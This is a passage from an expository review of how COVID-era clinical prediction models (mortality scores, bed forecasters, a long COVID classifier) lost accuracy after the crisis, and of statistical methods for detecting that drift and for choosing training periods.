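| Overprediction of second-wave deaths | Netherlands | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on March 2020 only | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |
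| Trained on the whole first wave, no date | 2.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Trained on the whole first wave, with date | 0.5 points | 5.2 points |

In the Netherlands, adding five more months of data removed most of the error and adding a date term removed nearly all the rest, but neither helped much in New York. A date term can only project the improvement that had already happened by August, and measuring that improvement requires enough patients from the later, calmer months. Van Klaveren and colleagues think the difference between the two places reflects unique aspects of the early pandemic in New York.

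A model can stay accurate when the outcome rate falls. The share of New York patients put on a ventilator fell from 16.9% to 10.4%, yet NOCOS's separate model for ventilation was off by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Second-wave patients arrived less ill, with clearly lower levels of two blood markers of inflammation and tissue damage that the model uses as inputs. The same inputs did not account for the fall in deaths, so the mortality model needed correction even though it covered the same hospitals, patients and months.

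In the Dutch data, a patient's chance of going to intensive care fell with age above 70, because the hospitals had a policy of not admitting older patients there. The researchers therefore tested the intensive-care predictions only on patients under 70. A model trained on patients of all ages would have treated very old age as lowering the need for intensive care.

### Barcelona, where the death rate stayed the same

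Sabzevari, Marateb and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics*, found a similar drift at a hospital in Barcelona, but there, unlike in New York, no one could have guessed it from the death rate. Their model predicts death in hospital within 45 days from age, sex, oxygenation, two blood tests and a score for other illnesses. They trained it on the first wave (March to September 2020) and applied it unchanged to the second (October to early December) and the third, for which the data end in February 2021.

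| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wave 1 | Wave 2 | 0.826 | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| Wave 1 | Wave 3 | 0.782 | 25.5% | 19.4% |
| Waves 1 and 2 | Wave 3 | 0.781 | 24.8% | 19.4% |

The model overpredicted deaths because patients in the second and third waves looked sicker on arrival but died at almost the same rate as those in the first, 20.1%. It predicted 93 deaths among the 366 patients in the third wave, and 71 died.

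This is concept drift in the strict sense, and changes in treatment are one plausible reason. The share of patients who received corticosteroids rose from 46% in the first wave to 83% in the second and 91% in the third, though Sabzevari and colleagues do not claim that this caused the drift. Recalibrating the model only for changes in the overall death rate between waves would have done nothing, because that rate had not changed. Comparing predicted with actual deaths reveals the problem.

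Adding the second wave to the training data barely helped. The second wave contributed only 181 patients, compared with 1,071 from the first, so the model still mostly reflected the spring and summer of 2020.

The model's ranking of patients may have become slightly worse by the third wave, but the 95% interval for the AUROC, based on 71 deaths, runs from 0.72 to 0.84 and includes the first wave's value. The researchers left out 29% of eligible patients because a measurement was missing, and those patients had a lower death rate than those included. Filling in the missing values statistically hardly changed the model's overall performance.

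### A Canadian score that stayed accurate

A Canadian mortality score for emergency patients held up better than any of these. It is based on data from 7,420 patients who came to emergency departments between March 2020 and January 2021. A doctor can calculate it at the bedside from eight items: age, sex, type of residence, means of arrival, chest pain, liver disease, breathing rate and how much oxygen the patient needs. Scores range from −1 to 19.

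The test covered 44,253 visits between February 2021 and September 2022, of which 3.7% ended in death. The AUROC was 0.88, down from 0.92 when the score was new, and predicted risks stayed close to actual ones. The death rate was 1.6% among patients who scored 10 or less and 54% among those who scored 15 or more.

The test period includes most of a year of earlier variants, because Omicron reached Canada only at the end of 2021, although the researchers present this as a test under Omicron. Patients from those earlier months were more like the ones the score was built on. The results pool all 20 months, so the average could hide a drop in accuracy in the last nine.

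A second analysis makes a large drop less likely. The researchers tried to improve the score using 16,559 visits in two provinces for which they knew the patients' vaccination status. They re-estimated the points for each item and tested vaccination as a new item. Vaccination had an odds ratio of 1.00 for death once the other items were in the model, so it was given no points. The updated score had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the original on the same visits, and the researchers recommended keeping the original.

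Vaccination greatly reduced deaths in the QCOVID data but added nothing to the Canadian score, probably because the two models use different inputs. QCOVID uses a patient's history, and vaccination changes what that history implies about the course of an infection. The Canadian score uses the patient's condition on arrival, so if vaccination keeps someone from needing oxygen, that patient already gets fewer points. A vaccinated patient who does arrive on a high flow of oxygen is at high risk, much like an unvaccinated one. Models that measure how ill a patient is now should therefore stay accurate longer than models that infer it from background risk.

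The Barcelona model also used measurements from arrival and still overpredicted within a year, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on such measurements.

### COVER, built for the pandemic from influenza patients

The COVER models are a separate case because they were built for COVID-19 without any COVID-19 data. At the start of the pandemic, researchers trained them on patients with influenza, hoping that similar people would do badly with both diseases. Separate models predict hospitalisation, respiratory failure and death. There was no plan to update them, and Fridgeirsson and Reps tested them on insured Americans with COVID-19 in each quarter from 2020 to early 2023. A decline in their performance can't come from learning pandemic conditions that later ended, so it shows how the disease and its patients changed.

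The AUROCs peaked around the start of 2021 and had fallen by about 0.07 by early 2023. Mass vaccination, new treatments and Omicron arrived in between, and the data can't separate their effects. Calibration, however, improved. The average gap between predicted and actual risk of hospitalisation was 26 percentage points in the first quarter of 2020 and much smaller after that, with a median of 2.5 points over all the quarters. For death, the median was 0.3 points.

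This is the opposite of what happened with QCOVID2, which still ranked patients by risk but lost its calibration. Fridgeirsson and Reps conclude that models like these may need only monitoring and occasional recalibration, not full retraining. But recalibration would not restore the lost AUROC.

The good calibration is also less impressive than it looks. A gap measured in percentage points tends to shrink when the outcome becomes rare. An error of 2.5 points is a third of the true rate when 7.5% of patients go to hospital, but it is larger than the true rate when 1.8% do, as in spring 2022. An overestimate of that size would then lead a hospital to prepare more than twice the beds it needed. Calibration could also improve over time without any change to the models. Hospitalisation was far more common in early 2020 than among the influenza patients, and the rate later fell towards the levels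 the models had been built for as testing widened and the disease became milder.

### The London bed forecaster

Unlike these models, the London system of King and colleagues predicts how many beds a hospital will need that night. The hospital was using a version trained on pandemic data when they published in July 2022. In seven steps, the system uses the live records of everyone in the emergency department to calculate a probability for each possible number of beds, including beds for people yet to arrive.

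The software estimates a patient's probability of admission with one of 12 XGBoost models, chosen by how long the patient has been in the department. When the patient arrives, the software has little more than age, means of arrival and past admissions. Blood results start to come in after an hour or so, and later the number of specialists consulted becomes a strong predictor of admission.

The software then combines the patients' probabilities. For three patients with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected number of admissions is 1.4. The chance of no admissions is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 9%, and similar calculations give 46% for one, 41% for two and 4% for three. A planner who prepares two beds will therefore be short only 4% of the time. The software next adjusts each probability for timing. If the first patient, once certain to be admitted, would have a 75% chance of leaving for a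 ward within four hours, the 0.8 becomes 0.6. The software then combines the reduced probabilities in the same way.

King and colleagues built separate models for the periods before and after 19 March 2020 and tested each on the last fifth of its period. They compared the forecasts for 16:00 to midnight with those from the usual method, a six-week rolling average.

| | Before COVID | During COVID |
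| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits | 109,465 | 104,504 |
| Test period | December 2019 to March 2020 | Spring and summer 2021 |
| AUROC of the 12 models | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.90 |
| Average error of the system | 4.0 beds (17%) | 4.2 beds (30%) |
| Average error of the rolling average | 6.5 beds (32%) | 4.9 beds (33%) |

Measured in beds, the system's error was almost as small during the pandemic as before it. As a share of admissions, the error nearly doubled, which suggests there were fewer admissions to predict in those eight hours. The system's advantage over the rolling average shrank from 38% to 14%. That advantage would matter more than the AUROC to a hospital deciding whether such a system is worth maintaining.

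The pandemic result also depended on a change to the timing step, which relies on how long recent patients waited for a bed. Waiting times had become erratic, so King and colleagues limited this step to data from the past six weeks. Because they could check each step's output separately, they could replace the part that had failed and keep the rest.

The live version updates the waiting times every night, so that part would adjust to the end of the pandemic within weeks. The 12 admission models, however, were trained on visits from November 2020 onwards, around the time same-day emergency care started. This start date sensibly excluded the collapse in visits in spring 2020 and every patient from before the new service, but it meant that all the training data came from pandemic months.

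Two inputs could cause trouble later. One is the indicator of COVID-19 surges in the pandemic versions, which is tied to the crisis. The other is the quarter of the year, which the step that estimates new arrivals partly relies on. Data from November 2020 to July 2021 contain only one winter, much of it in lockdown, so a forecaster who fitted that step to those months alone would expect too few arrivals in a normal January. King and colleagues write that models should ideally be trained on more than one full year of data.

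Regular retraining would solve both problems, but the published tests end in July 2021, so they don't cover how the live version performed in the winters that followed. The team planned to have a later release warn users if the predictions became less reliable.

### A classifier that lost its starting point

A model can also fail because the records it needs no longer exist. In 2021, American researchers built a classifier that searches health records for patients who probably have long COVID, the symptoms that persist after an infection. It used the infection date as its starting point, which was reasonable at the time because most known infections had a dated laboratory test.

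Counting from the date of a recorded infection stopped working after 2022. People tested themselves at home or not at all, so infections went unrecorded, and many patients had been infected more than once, which left no single date to start from. The model produced no output for patients without a recorded test, even those with typical long COVID symptoms, so recalibration can't help them.

Crosskey, McIntee and colleagues rebuilt the classifier without the infection date in *Re-engineering a machine learning phenotype to adapt to the changing COVID-19 landscape* (2025). The new version divides each patient's record into overlapping 100-day periods and estimates the probability of long COVID in each. If a period includes a known infection, the model excludes records from one week before the diagnosis to four weeks after, to avoid confusing acute COVID with long COVID. The researchers trained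 it on 72,745 patient records, about half of them from people with long COVID, and ran it on 5.9 million patients with data up to June 2023.

The researchers also ran their long COVID model on records from before 2020. Nobody could have had long COVID then, so every patient the model flags in those records is a false alarm. Few models can be tested this cleanly, and the test is possible here only because the crisis had a definite beginning.

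The new classifier's AUROC was 0.90. The study doesn't measure how far the old one had declined, so the case shows why a model needed replacing but not how many patients it was missing. The 0.90 also depends on how long COVID is defined. Castro, Gainer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of EHR computable phenotypes for Long COVID*, used self-reported symptoms from 1,501 study participants to identify who had the condition, on the grounds that doctors record it inconsistently. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.80. The two figures can't be used to rank the classifiers because they come from different patients and definitions, but they suggest that symptoms are harder to recover from health records than diagnoses are.

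### How late the tests run

The following table lists the models by the last patients on whom researchers tested them.

| Model | Training data | Last test patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NOCOS and COPE | March to August 2020 | December 2020 |
| Barcelona | March to September 2020 | February 2021 |
| London bed forecaster | From March 2020 | July 2021 |
| QCOVID1 | January to April 2020 | March 2022 |
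| QCOVID2 | Second wave, 2020–21 | March 2022 |
| Canadian score | March 2020 to January 2021 | September 2022 |
| VACO Index | Early pandemic | March 2023 |
| COVER | Influenza patients | Early 2023 |

The VACO Index is a score for the risk of death that researchers developed among American veterans early in the pandemic. Bui and colleagues used it as a benchmark for their own models, and theirs is one of the few studies to run a crisis-trained score on patients from 2023. None of these tests uses data from 2024 or later, and only the London one concerns beds. The evidence that crisis-trained models overpredict is good for the second and third years of the pandemic, but for later years it rests mostly on the mechanisms that would cause overprediction.

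The gap exists partly because researchers tend to replace old models instead of testing them. Bui and colleagues built new models because most existing ones predated Omicron and widespread immunity. They split their data by hospital rather than by date, so their results don't show how the new models will perform over time either.

Another reason is that the patients have become hard to define. The QCOVID comparison stops on 31 March 2022 because free testing in England became much less available after that. A test of QCOVID2 on people with a positive result in 2024 would cover a smaller and probably sicker group, since mild cases rarely get a recorded test. The model overestimated risk under Omicron, so it might look better calibrated in 2024 because these patients would be at higher risk.

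The share of people with COVID-19 who went to hospital varies widely between datasets, even over the same months. Between spring 2022 and early 2023, it was about 2 to 3% among the insured Americans in Fridgeirsson and Reps's data and 6.7% among the veterans. A hospital therefore can't use a national study to judge whether its own crisis-trained model still works, and has to compare the model's predictions with its own admissions.

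## Detecting that conditions have changed

A hospital learns within hours whether it will admit a patient, so it can check an admission model almost at once. To check a model that predicts death within 180 days, it has to wait half a year. In the meantime, it can check only whether the patients' records, or the way the model uses them, have changed. These checks can warn of a problem earlier, but they can't show that the predictions have become wrong.

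### Comparing new records with old ones

The population stability index measures how far the distribution of one input has moved. An analyst divides the input into bins, calculates

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

for each bin, and adds up the results. Suppose 70% of patients used to walk in and 30% came by ambulance, and the split is now 50/50. The first bin contributes −0.2 × ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.067 and the second 0.2 × ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.102, so the index is 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a large one. This change is therefore moderate.

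The rule of thumb does not adjust for sample size. Even if nothing has changed, an input with ten equal bins has an average index of about 0.2 in a sample of 50 patients. With 5,000 patients, the average is about 0.002.

The index is also calculated for one input at a time, so it can miss a change in how inputs are related. Suppose half the patients are old and half arrive by ambulance. If the old patients come by ambulance in one year and the young ones do in the next, the share in each bin stays the same and both indices are zero. A classifier trained to distinguish earlier records from later ones can find this change. The analyst labels each record with its period, trains the classifier on some of the records to predict the label, and measures its AUROC on the rest. A value near 0.5 means that the classifier can't distinguish the periods. If the value is clearly higher, the inputs that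 the classifier relies on most show what has changed.

How well this works depends on the data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, compared several detection methods, including a classifier test of this kind. The test detected the change in 98% of trials with records of 50 heart disease patients from different hospitals, but in only 15% with records of ten patients. With 50 pictures from a subtly different photo collection, it detected the change in 4% of trials, less than the 10% false-alarm rate the researchers allowed.

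With enough data, input checks can be too sensitive. A classifier can separate two periods perfectly because the hospital added a complaint code, even if the predictions are as good as before. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests on single inputs can lead to unnecessary retraining for this reason. At the Perth general hospital, for example, the static model did well in 2018 despite a changed mix of complaints.

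Input checks can also miss a harmful change. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination, which would dangerously overestimate deaths after vaccination. If the inputs don't include vaccination status, the new records may look much like the old ones.

### What changed in Southampton

Duckworth and colleagues checked for change by measuring their admission model's performance. They trained the model on 40,309 attendances from 2019, then tested it on 37,367 attendances up to the lockdown of 23 March 2020 and on 4,726 from then until the end of April. The AUROC fell from 0.856 (95% interval 0.852 to 0.859) before the lockdown to 0.826 (0.814 to 0.837) after it. The intervals don't overlap, so the fall is probably real, though small. The weekly AUROC showed no detectable fall in the first weeks of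 March, although the patients and the department's procedures had already changed.

Precision, the share of predicted admissions that are correct, rose on average during the pandemic because doctors were admitting a larger share of patients, even though the model had got worse. When the researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 75% of admissions in each period, it wrongly flagged a larger share of the patients who went home during the pandemic than before it.

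Duckworth and colleagues calculated SHAP values to find out what had changed. These values divide a single prediction into contributions from each input. An input's contribution is the average change in the prediction when that input's value is added, taken over different combinations of the other inputs. They ignored the signs and expressed each contribution as a share of the patient's total. For example, if arrival by ambulance contributes +0.2, young age −0.1 and fast breathing +0.1, the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. They then averaged the shares by week. Without the conversion to shares, most inputs would have seemed to become more important simply because the admission rate had risen.

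| Input | Importance in the pandemic | Likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breathing rate | Rose | Staff recorded vital signs for more patients to assess their COVID-19 risk |
| Triage discriminator (details of the complaint) | Rose | Staff used it to record specific viral symptoms |
| Means of arrival | Rose | Fewer people with minor problems walked in |
| Main complaint | Fell | There was no COVID-19 category at first, so staff chose vague ones such as "unwell adult" |
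| Number of other illnesses | Fell | Not explained |

A hospital learns much more from this than from a fall of 0.03 in the AUROC. A change in how staff use a complaint field, for instance, calls for a different response from a change in which patients arrive. But Duckworth and colleagues set no threshold for an alarm, so we don't know how often their method would raise a false one. Breathing rate had also become more important in December 2019, probably because of flu. Their data cover 13 months and include only one winter, which is too little to learn what a normal winter looks like.

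SHAP values depend only on the model and its inputs, so a new service such as London's same-day emergency care would leave them unchanged. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that a fall in performance while SHAP values stay stable would point to concept drift, but measuring that fall requires outcome data. They acknowledge that their method cannot formally detect concept drift.

Inputs can also change while a model's performance holds up. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which studied X-rays from when COVID-19 emerged, found that performance alone was a poor guide to whether the data had changed. A hospital that wants to detect changes in both therefore has to monitor the inputs as well as performance.

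### Charting the errors

For a bed forecast, the most direct check is to subtract the actual number of admissions from the predicted number. The model's probabilities determine how much error to expect from chance. If 50 patients each have a 30% chance of admission, the forecast is 15 beds and the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 3.2 beds. If doctors admit 10 of them, the forecast is 5 beds too high. Dividing this error by the standard deviation gives the standardised error, *z*, which is about 1.5 here.

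A control chart plots forecast errors over time, usually with limits three standard deviations above and below their average. Chance alone puts an error outside these limits about once in 370 observations. The chart detects large errors quickly but is slow to detect small, persistent ones. If the average error rises by one standard deviation, an error crosses a limit after about 44 observations on average.

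A cumulative sum is faster because it remembers earlier errors:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

The allowance *k* keeps the sum near zero when errors are ordinary, and an alarm goes off when the sum exceeds *h*. In this invented example, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5, and a shift of one standard deviation happens just before the first day. The shift adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per observation on average, so the alarm goes off after roughly ten observations.

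| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

None of these errors comes near the control chart's limit of 3, but the sum passes 5 on the tenth day. This version detects forecasts that are too high, and a second sum with the signs reversed detects forecasts that are too low. If the errors were independent and there were no shift, each sum would raise a false alarm about once in 930 observations. But a bad flu week affects several days in a row, so false alarms will be more frequent.

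### A blood-culture model in Amsterdam

Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, used control charts on a live model that predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive, so that doctors can avoid testing patients at low risk. From October 2021 to September 2022, the model made predictions that doctors couldn't see for 3,035 emergency visits at an Amsterdam hospital.

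The model was tested late in the pandemic, and its training data probably came from both before and during the pandemic. *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2022) dates the training data to between 2016 and 2021. The 2023 paper reports that the data contained no COVID-19 patients, which is hard to reconcile with those dates.

The monthly AUROC averaged 0.78, ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, and stayed within the chart's limits. The share of these patients whom doctors admitted fell as the hospital relaxed its COVID-19 rules, and it did cross its limits. Schinkel and colleagues conclude that the model was robust and needed no recalibration.

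The charts can rule out a collapse in AUROC, but not a moderate decline. There were only about 34 positive cultures a month, so chance alone would give the monthly AUROC a standard deviation of roughly 0.05. Limits three standard deviations from the center line would be near 0.63 and 0.93. If the true AUROC had fallen to 0.70, only about one month in twelve would have crossed the lower limit. A cumulative sum chart would have taken about five months to detect the same fall.

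The evidence on calibration is weaker still. The researchers took the model's Brier score of 0.10 as a sign of good calibration. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). But 13.4% of cultures were positive, and a model that gave every patient a risk of 13.4% would have scored 0.116. The Brier score also depends on how well the model ranks patients by risk, not only on calibration. A chart of predicted minus actual positive cultures would have tested calibration directly.

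The limits on these charts came from the same twelve months they were meant to check, so a model that performed equally badly all year would have stayed within them. In this case the researchers could also compare the average AUROC with earlier tests of the model, which had given 0.75 to 0.81.

### Alarms for harmful changes only

A hospital that tests for a change every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the tests are independent. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that avoids this problem. The user chooses a limit, such as 5%, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below it, however long the test runs.

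The test doesn't respond to changes in the patients unless errors increase. It calculates an upper bound for the model's error rate before deployment and a lower bound for its average error rate since then. If the upper bound is 12% and the hospital tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off only when the lower bound exceeds 17%. The lower bound is more conservative than an ordinary one because it has to hold at every point in time at once. The guarantee requires independent observations, an error measure with a fixed maximum, and true outcomes, which may arrive late.

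The drawback is that the test averages errors over the whole time since deployment. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for its first 1,000 patients and 25% after that. The average reaches 15% only after another 500 patients, even without allowing for chance. If the error rate had stayed at 10% for 10,000 patients, the average would take another 5,000 to reach 15%. A model that worked well throughout a long crisis could therefore make many errors afterward before the test raised an alarm.

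*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current error rate instead, using a method based on betting. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 10%. With one simple choice of bet, each error multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.9. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the wealth doesn't grow on average, since 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so an alarm set at 20 has at most that chance of being triggered falsely.

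If the error rate is 30% from the start, the monitor's wealth typically reaches 20 after about 25 patients. It takes longer after a period with few errors, because the monitor will have lost most of its wealth. Betting less when errors are rare can limit these losses. The method needs the true outcome after each decision.

### Monitoring with few outcomes or none

When true outcomes are scarce, a second model can guess the missing ones. Suppose its guesses put the monitored model's error rate at 12%. On the few cases with known outcomes, the guesses imply an error rate of 11%, but the true rate is 15%. The guesses understate the error rate by 4 points on those cases, so the corrected overall estimate is 16%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds this correction to Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.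 The resulting test's false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the guesses are, but better guesses lead to earlier alarms.

Adding guessed outcomes gave a modest gain in their experiments. They monitored a language model that answered questions, using one known outcome and 15 guessed ones at each step, and introduced harder questions at step 200. The average error rate exceeded the tolerance at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 when they used only the known outcomes.

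Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, detect harmful changes without using new outcomes. They train a second model to recognise cases where the original model is likely to be wrong, then track how common those cases become. They tested this on American census data, with models trained in one state in 2014 and applied to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

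The monitor's guarantee against false alarms assumes that cases wrongly marked as likely errors don't become more common after deployment, which nobody can check without outcomes. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many harmful changes the monitor misses. If doctors start sending home patients whose records look the same as those of patients they used to admit, the second model can't detect the new errors.

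Nguyen and colleagues' method instead generates many slightly different versions of a model and measures how often the most deviant version contradicts the main prediction. It raises an alarm if this happens more often than it did on ordinary data. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods after that. Its performance barely fell, and the method raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, its performance fell and the method detected this. The method's false-alarm rate applies to each test separately, so false alarms would accumulate over years of monitoring.

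The largest of these hospital studies, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), uses records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and also covers the start of the pandemic. Its model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and the first eight months of 2020. Their detector compares the distribution of the model's outputs in old and new records, so it tends to ignore changes that hardly affect the predictions.

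The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which measures heart damage. It did find one when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. The AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases, one of the affected groups. The researchers needed outcomes to establish this drop, since the detector finds only a change in outputs.

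When Subasri and colleagues compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data, the detector found no shift. With a moving 14-day window, it found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown, that pooling the data had hidden. But testing every day also produces false alarms. At the threshold of 0.01, which worked best for updating the model, about 550 daily tests would produce five or six on average. These would tend to cluster because the windows overlap. The researchers give no guarantee about false alarms across the whole series of tests.

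### Choosing the reference period

All these methods compare the present with an earlier period, and at the end of a crisis the choice of that period can determine whether they raise an alarm. Suppose the share of patients who walk in fell from 70% to 50% during the crisis and is now recovering. The table shows the population stability index at each stage of the recovery.

| Patients who walk in now | Compared with before the crisis | Compared with the crisis |
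| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 65% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.00 | 0.17 |

If the reference period is the crisis, a full return to pre-crisis conditions triggers the alarm, which is useful for a crisis-trained model because the patients no longer resemble those in its training data. If the reference period is before the crisis, the index falls as patients return, and staff may conclude that nothing is wrong just as the model's errors are growing. When the share is 60%, both comparisons show little change, although the share is ten points from its value in each period.

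The best reference for checking inputs is usually the model's training data. Comparing new data with the years before the crisis is also useful for seeing whether patients have returned to normal, but it doesn't show whether the model suits them. Comparing each month with the one before is the worst choice for a slow recovery. If the share of walk-ins rises by one percentage point a month, the monthly index is about 0.0004, which is too low to trigger an alarm even after the share has risen by 20 points.

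A crisis is a poor baseline for a chart of a model's errors because it makes large errors look normal. Napoli and colleagues' forecasts for the adult departments were off by about 12% during the pandemic, so an error of 8% afterwards would look like an improvement on a chart based on those months. A better baseline is the accuracy the hospital needs or, for admission models, the error expected if the model's probabilities are correct.

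### Errors that stay hidden

Even a cumulative sum can miss the errors of a slow recovery. In the earlier example of visits recovering over a year, the forecasts were too low by about 0.6 standard deviations. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the sum would take about two years on average to detect this, and the recovery would be over by then.

Late outcomes add to the delay. If a hospital checks a model of 180-day mortality once a month, a shift of one standard deviation takes about ten months of data to detect, and the last of those outcomes arrives six months later. Using outcomes as soon as they come in biases the check, because a death is known on the day it happens but survival is certain only after 180 days. Deaths are therefore overrepresented among the early results, and a crisis-trained model that predicts too many deaths could look accurate. While waiting for outcomes, hospitals can follow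 the distribution of predicted risks, as *TRIAGE* recommends, and check patient groups separately. The total can hide errors within groups, for example when a model predicts five beds too many for older patients and five too few for younger ones.

People also act on predictions, which can change the outcomes. Suppose a model predicts 60 admissions when doctors would normally admit 50. The hospital opens ten extra beds, and doctors use six of them for borderline patients they would otherwise have sent home. Admissions reach 56, so the recorded error is 4 instead of 10. This effect makes the model harder to check. Timans and colleagues cite the argument that a useful model should change the world it predicts, so a shift in the data can be a sign of success.

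The Amsterdam researchers avoided this problem by hiding the predictions, but it would return once doctors used them. Patients with a low predicted risk would no longer have a blood culture, so nobody would find out which of those predictions were wrong. If it is safe, a hospital could keep testing a small random sample of these patients.

Before relying on a monitor, a hospital can try it on past data. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* recommends testing detection methods on shifts that a deployed system has already been through. To test whether a monitor can detect the end of a crisis, the data should include the recovery as well as the collapse. Southampton's data stop in April 2020 and Toronto's in August 2020, so neither study shows how its method would have performed as the pandemic ended. Amsterdam's data cover a period when restrictions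 were easing, but there were so few positive cultures a month that only a large fall in performance would have been visible.

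## Choosing which months to train on

After a crisis, a forecaster has to decide which past months to train the next model on. Suppose a department had 100 visits a month for 24 months, then 60 a month during a 12-month crisis, and has since had six months at a new level. The last three columns show the forecast from a model that averages its training data if the new level is 100, 90 or 70 visits a month.

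| Choice | Assumption about the new regime | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every month | It is a blend of normal times and the crisis | 89 | 87 | 84 |
| Delete the crisis months | It resembles the time before the crisis | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| Mark the crisis months with an indicator | It resembles the time before, and the crisis effect is over | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| Give crisis months a quarter of the normal weight | It mostly resembles the time before, with traces of the crisis | 96 | 95 | 91 |
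| Start again from the break | It resembles neither, and six months are enough to learn it | 100 | 90 | 70 |

An indicator variable equals 1 in the marked months and 0 in all others. Here it absorbs the whole difference between the crisis months and the others, so marking the crisis months gives the same forecast as deleting them. In a larger model the two forecasts can differ, because the marked months still help to estimate other effects, such as the effect of temperature.

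When the new level is 90, training on every month gives better forecasts than deleting the crisis months, but only because the high months before the crisis and the low months during it happen to offset each other. *Forecasting Company Fundamentals* (2024), which covers forecasts of companies' accounts up to a year ahead, reports that errors stayed high well after the first pandemic quarters. It attributes this partly to models learning from pandemic data and then forecasting quarters with different dynamics.

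Starting again gives the right answer in all three columns because visits in this example don't vary by chance. Real counts are noisy, so a six-month average can be far from the true level.

### Why old data can still help

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that including data from before a known break can reduce forecast error, although forecasters usually fit their model only to the data after it. Old data bias the estimate towards a level that no longer applies, but also make it less sensitive to chance, which lowers its variance. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so old data help if they reduce the variance by more than they increase the squared bias.

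Suppose monthly visits vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10, a break has shifted their average by 5, and the forecaster has 12 months of data from before the break.

| New months | Data used | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | New only | 0 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| 4 | Old and new | 14.06 | 6.25 | 20.31 |
| 12 | New only | 0 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| 12 | Old and new | 6.25 | 4.17 | 10.42 |

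With four new months, their average has a variance of 100/4 = 25. Adding the 12 old months lowers the variance to 100/16 = 6.25. But three-quarters of the data are then off by 5, so the average is off by 3.75, which adds 14.06 when squared. The expected squared error is therefore 20.3, which is less than 25, so the forecaster should keep the old data. With 12 new months, the error is 10.4 with the old data and 8.3 without it, so the forecaster should drop the old data. The two choices are equally good at six new months.

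These figures measure the error in the estimated average. Chance variation in the month being forecast adds 100 to each, so with four new months the totals are 120.3 and 125, a difference of about 4%.

In this simple case, pooling is better whenever

shift² < σ² × (1/old months + 1/new months),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the estimated shift. Old data therefore help as long as the true shift is smaller than the typical error in measuring it. With four new months that standard error is 5.8, so the forecaster could not reliably tell a shift of 5 from no shift at all.

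Using only some of the old months would be better still. Adding four old months to the four new ones would reduce the error to 18.8, and adding two to 12 new ones would reduce it to 7.7. But calculating these numbers requires knowing the size of the shift. When Pesaran and Timmermann tested a method that estimates the best number of old observations, it generally did slightly worse than using only data from after the estimated break.

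They also showed that old data are less useful if they are noisier than the new data. If the 12 old months came from a crisis and had a standard deviation of 20, pooling them with four new months would give an error of 34.4, well above 25. The case for keeping old data is therefore stronger for 2019 than for 2020.

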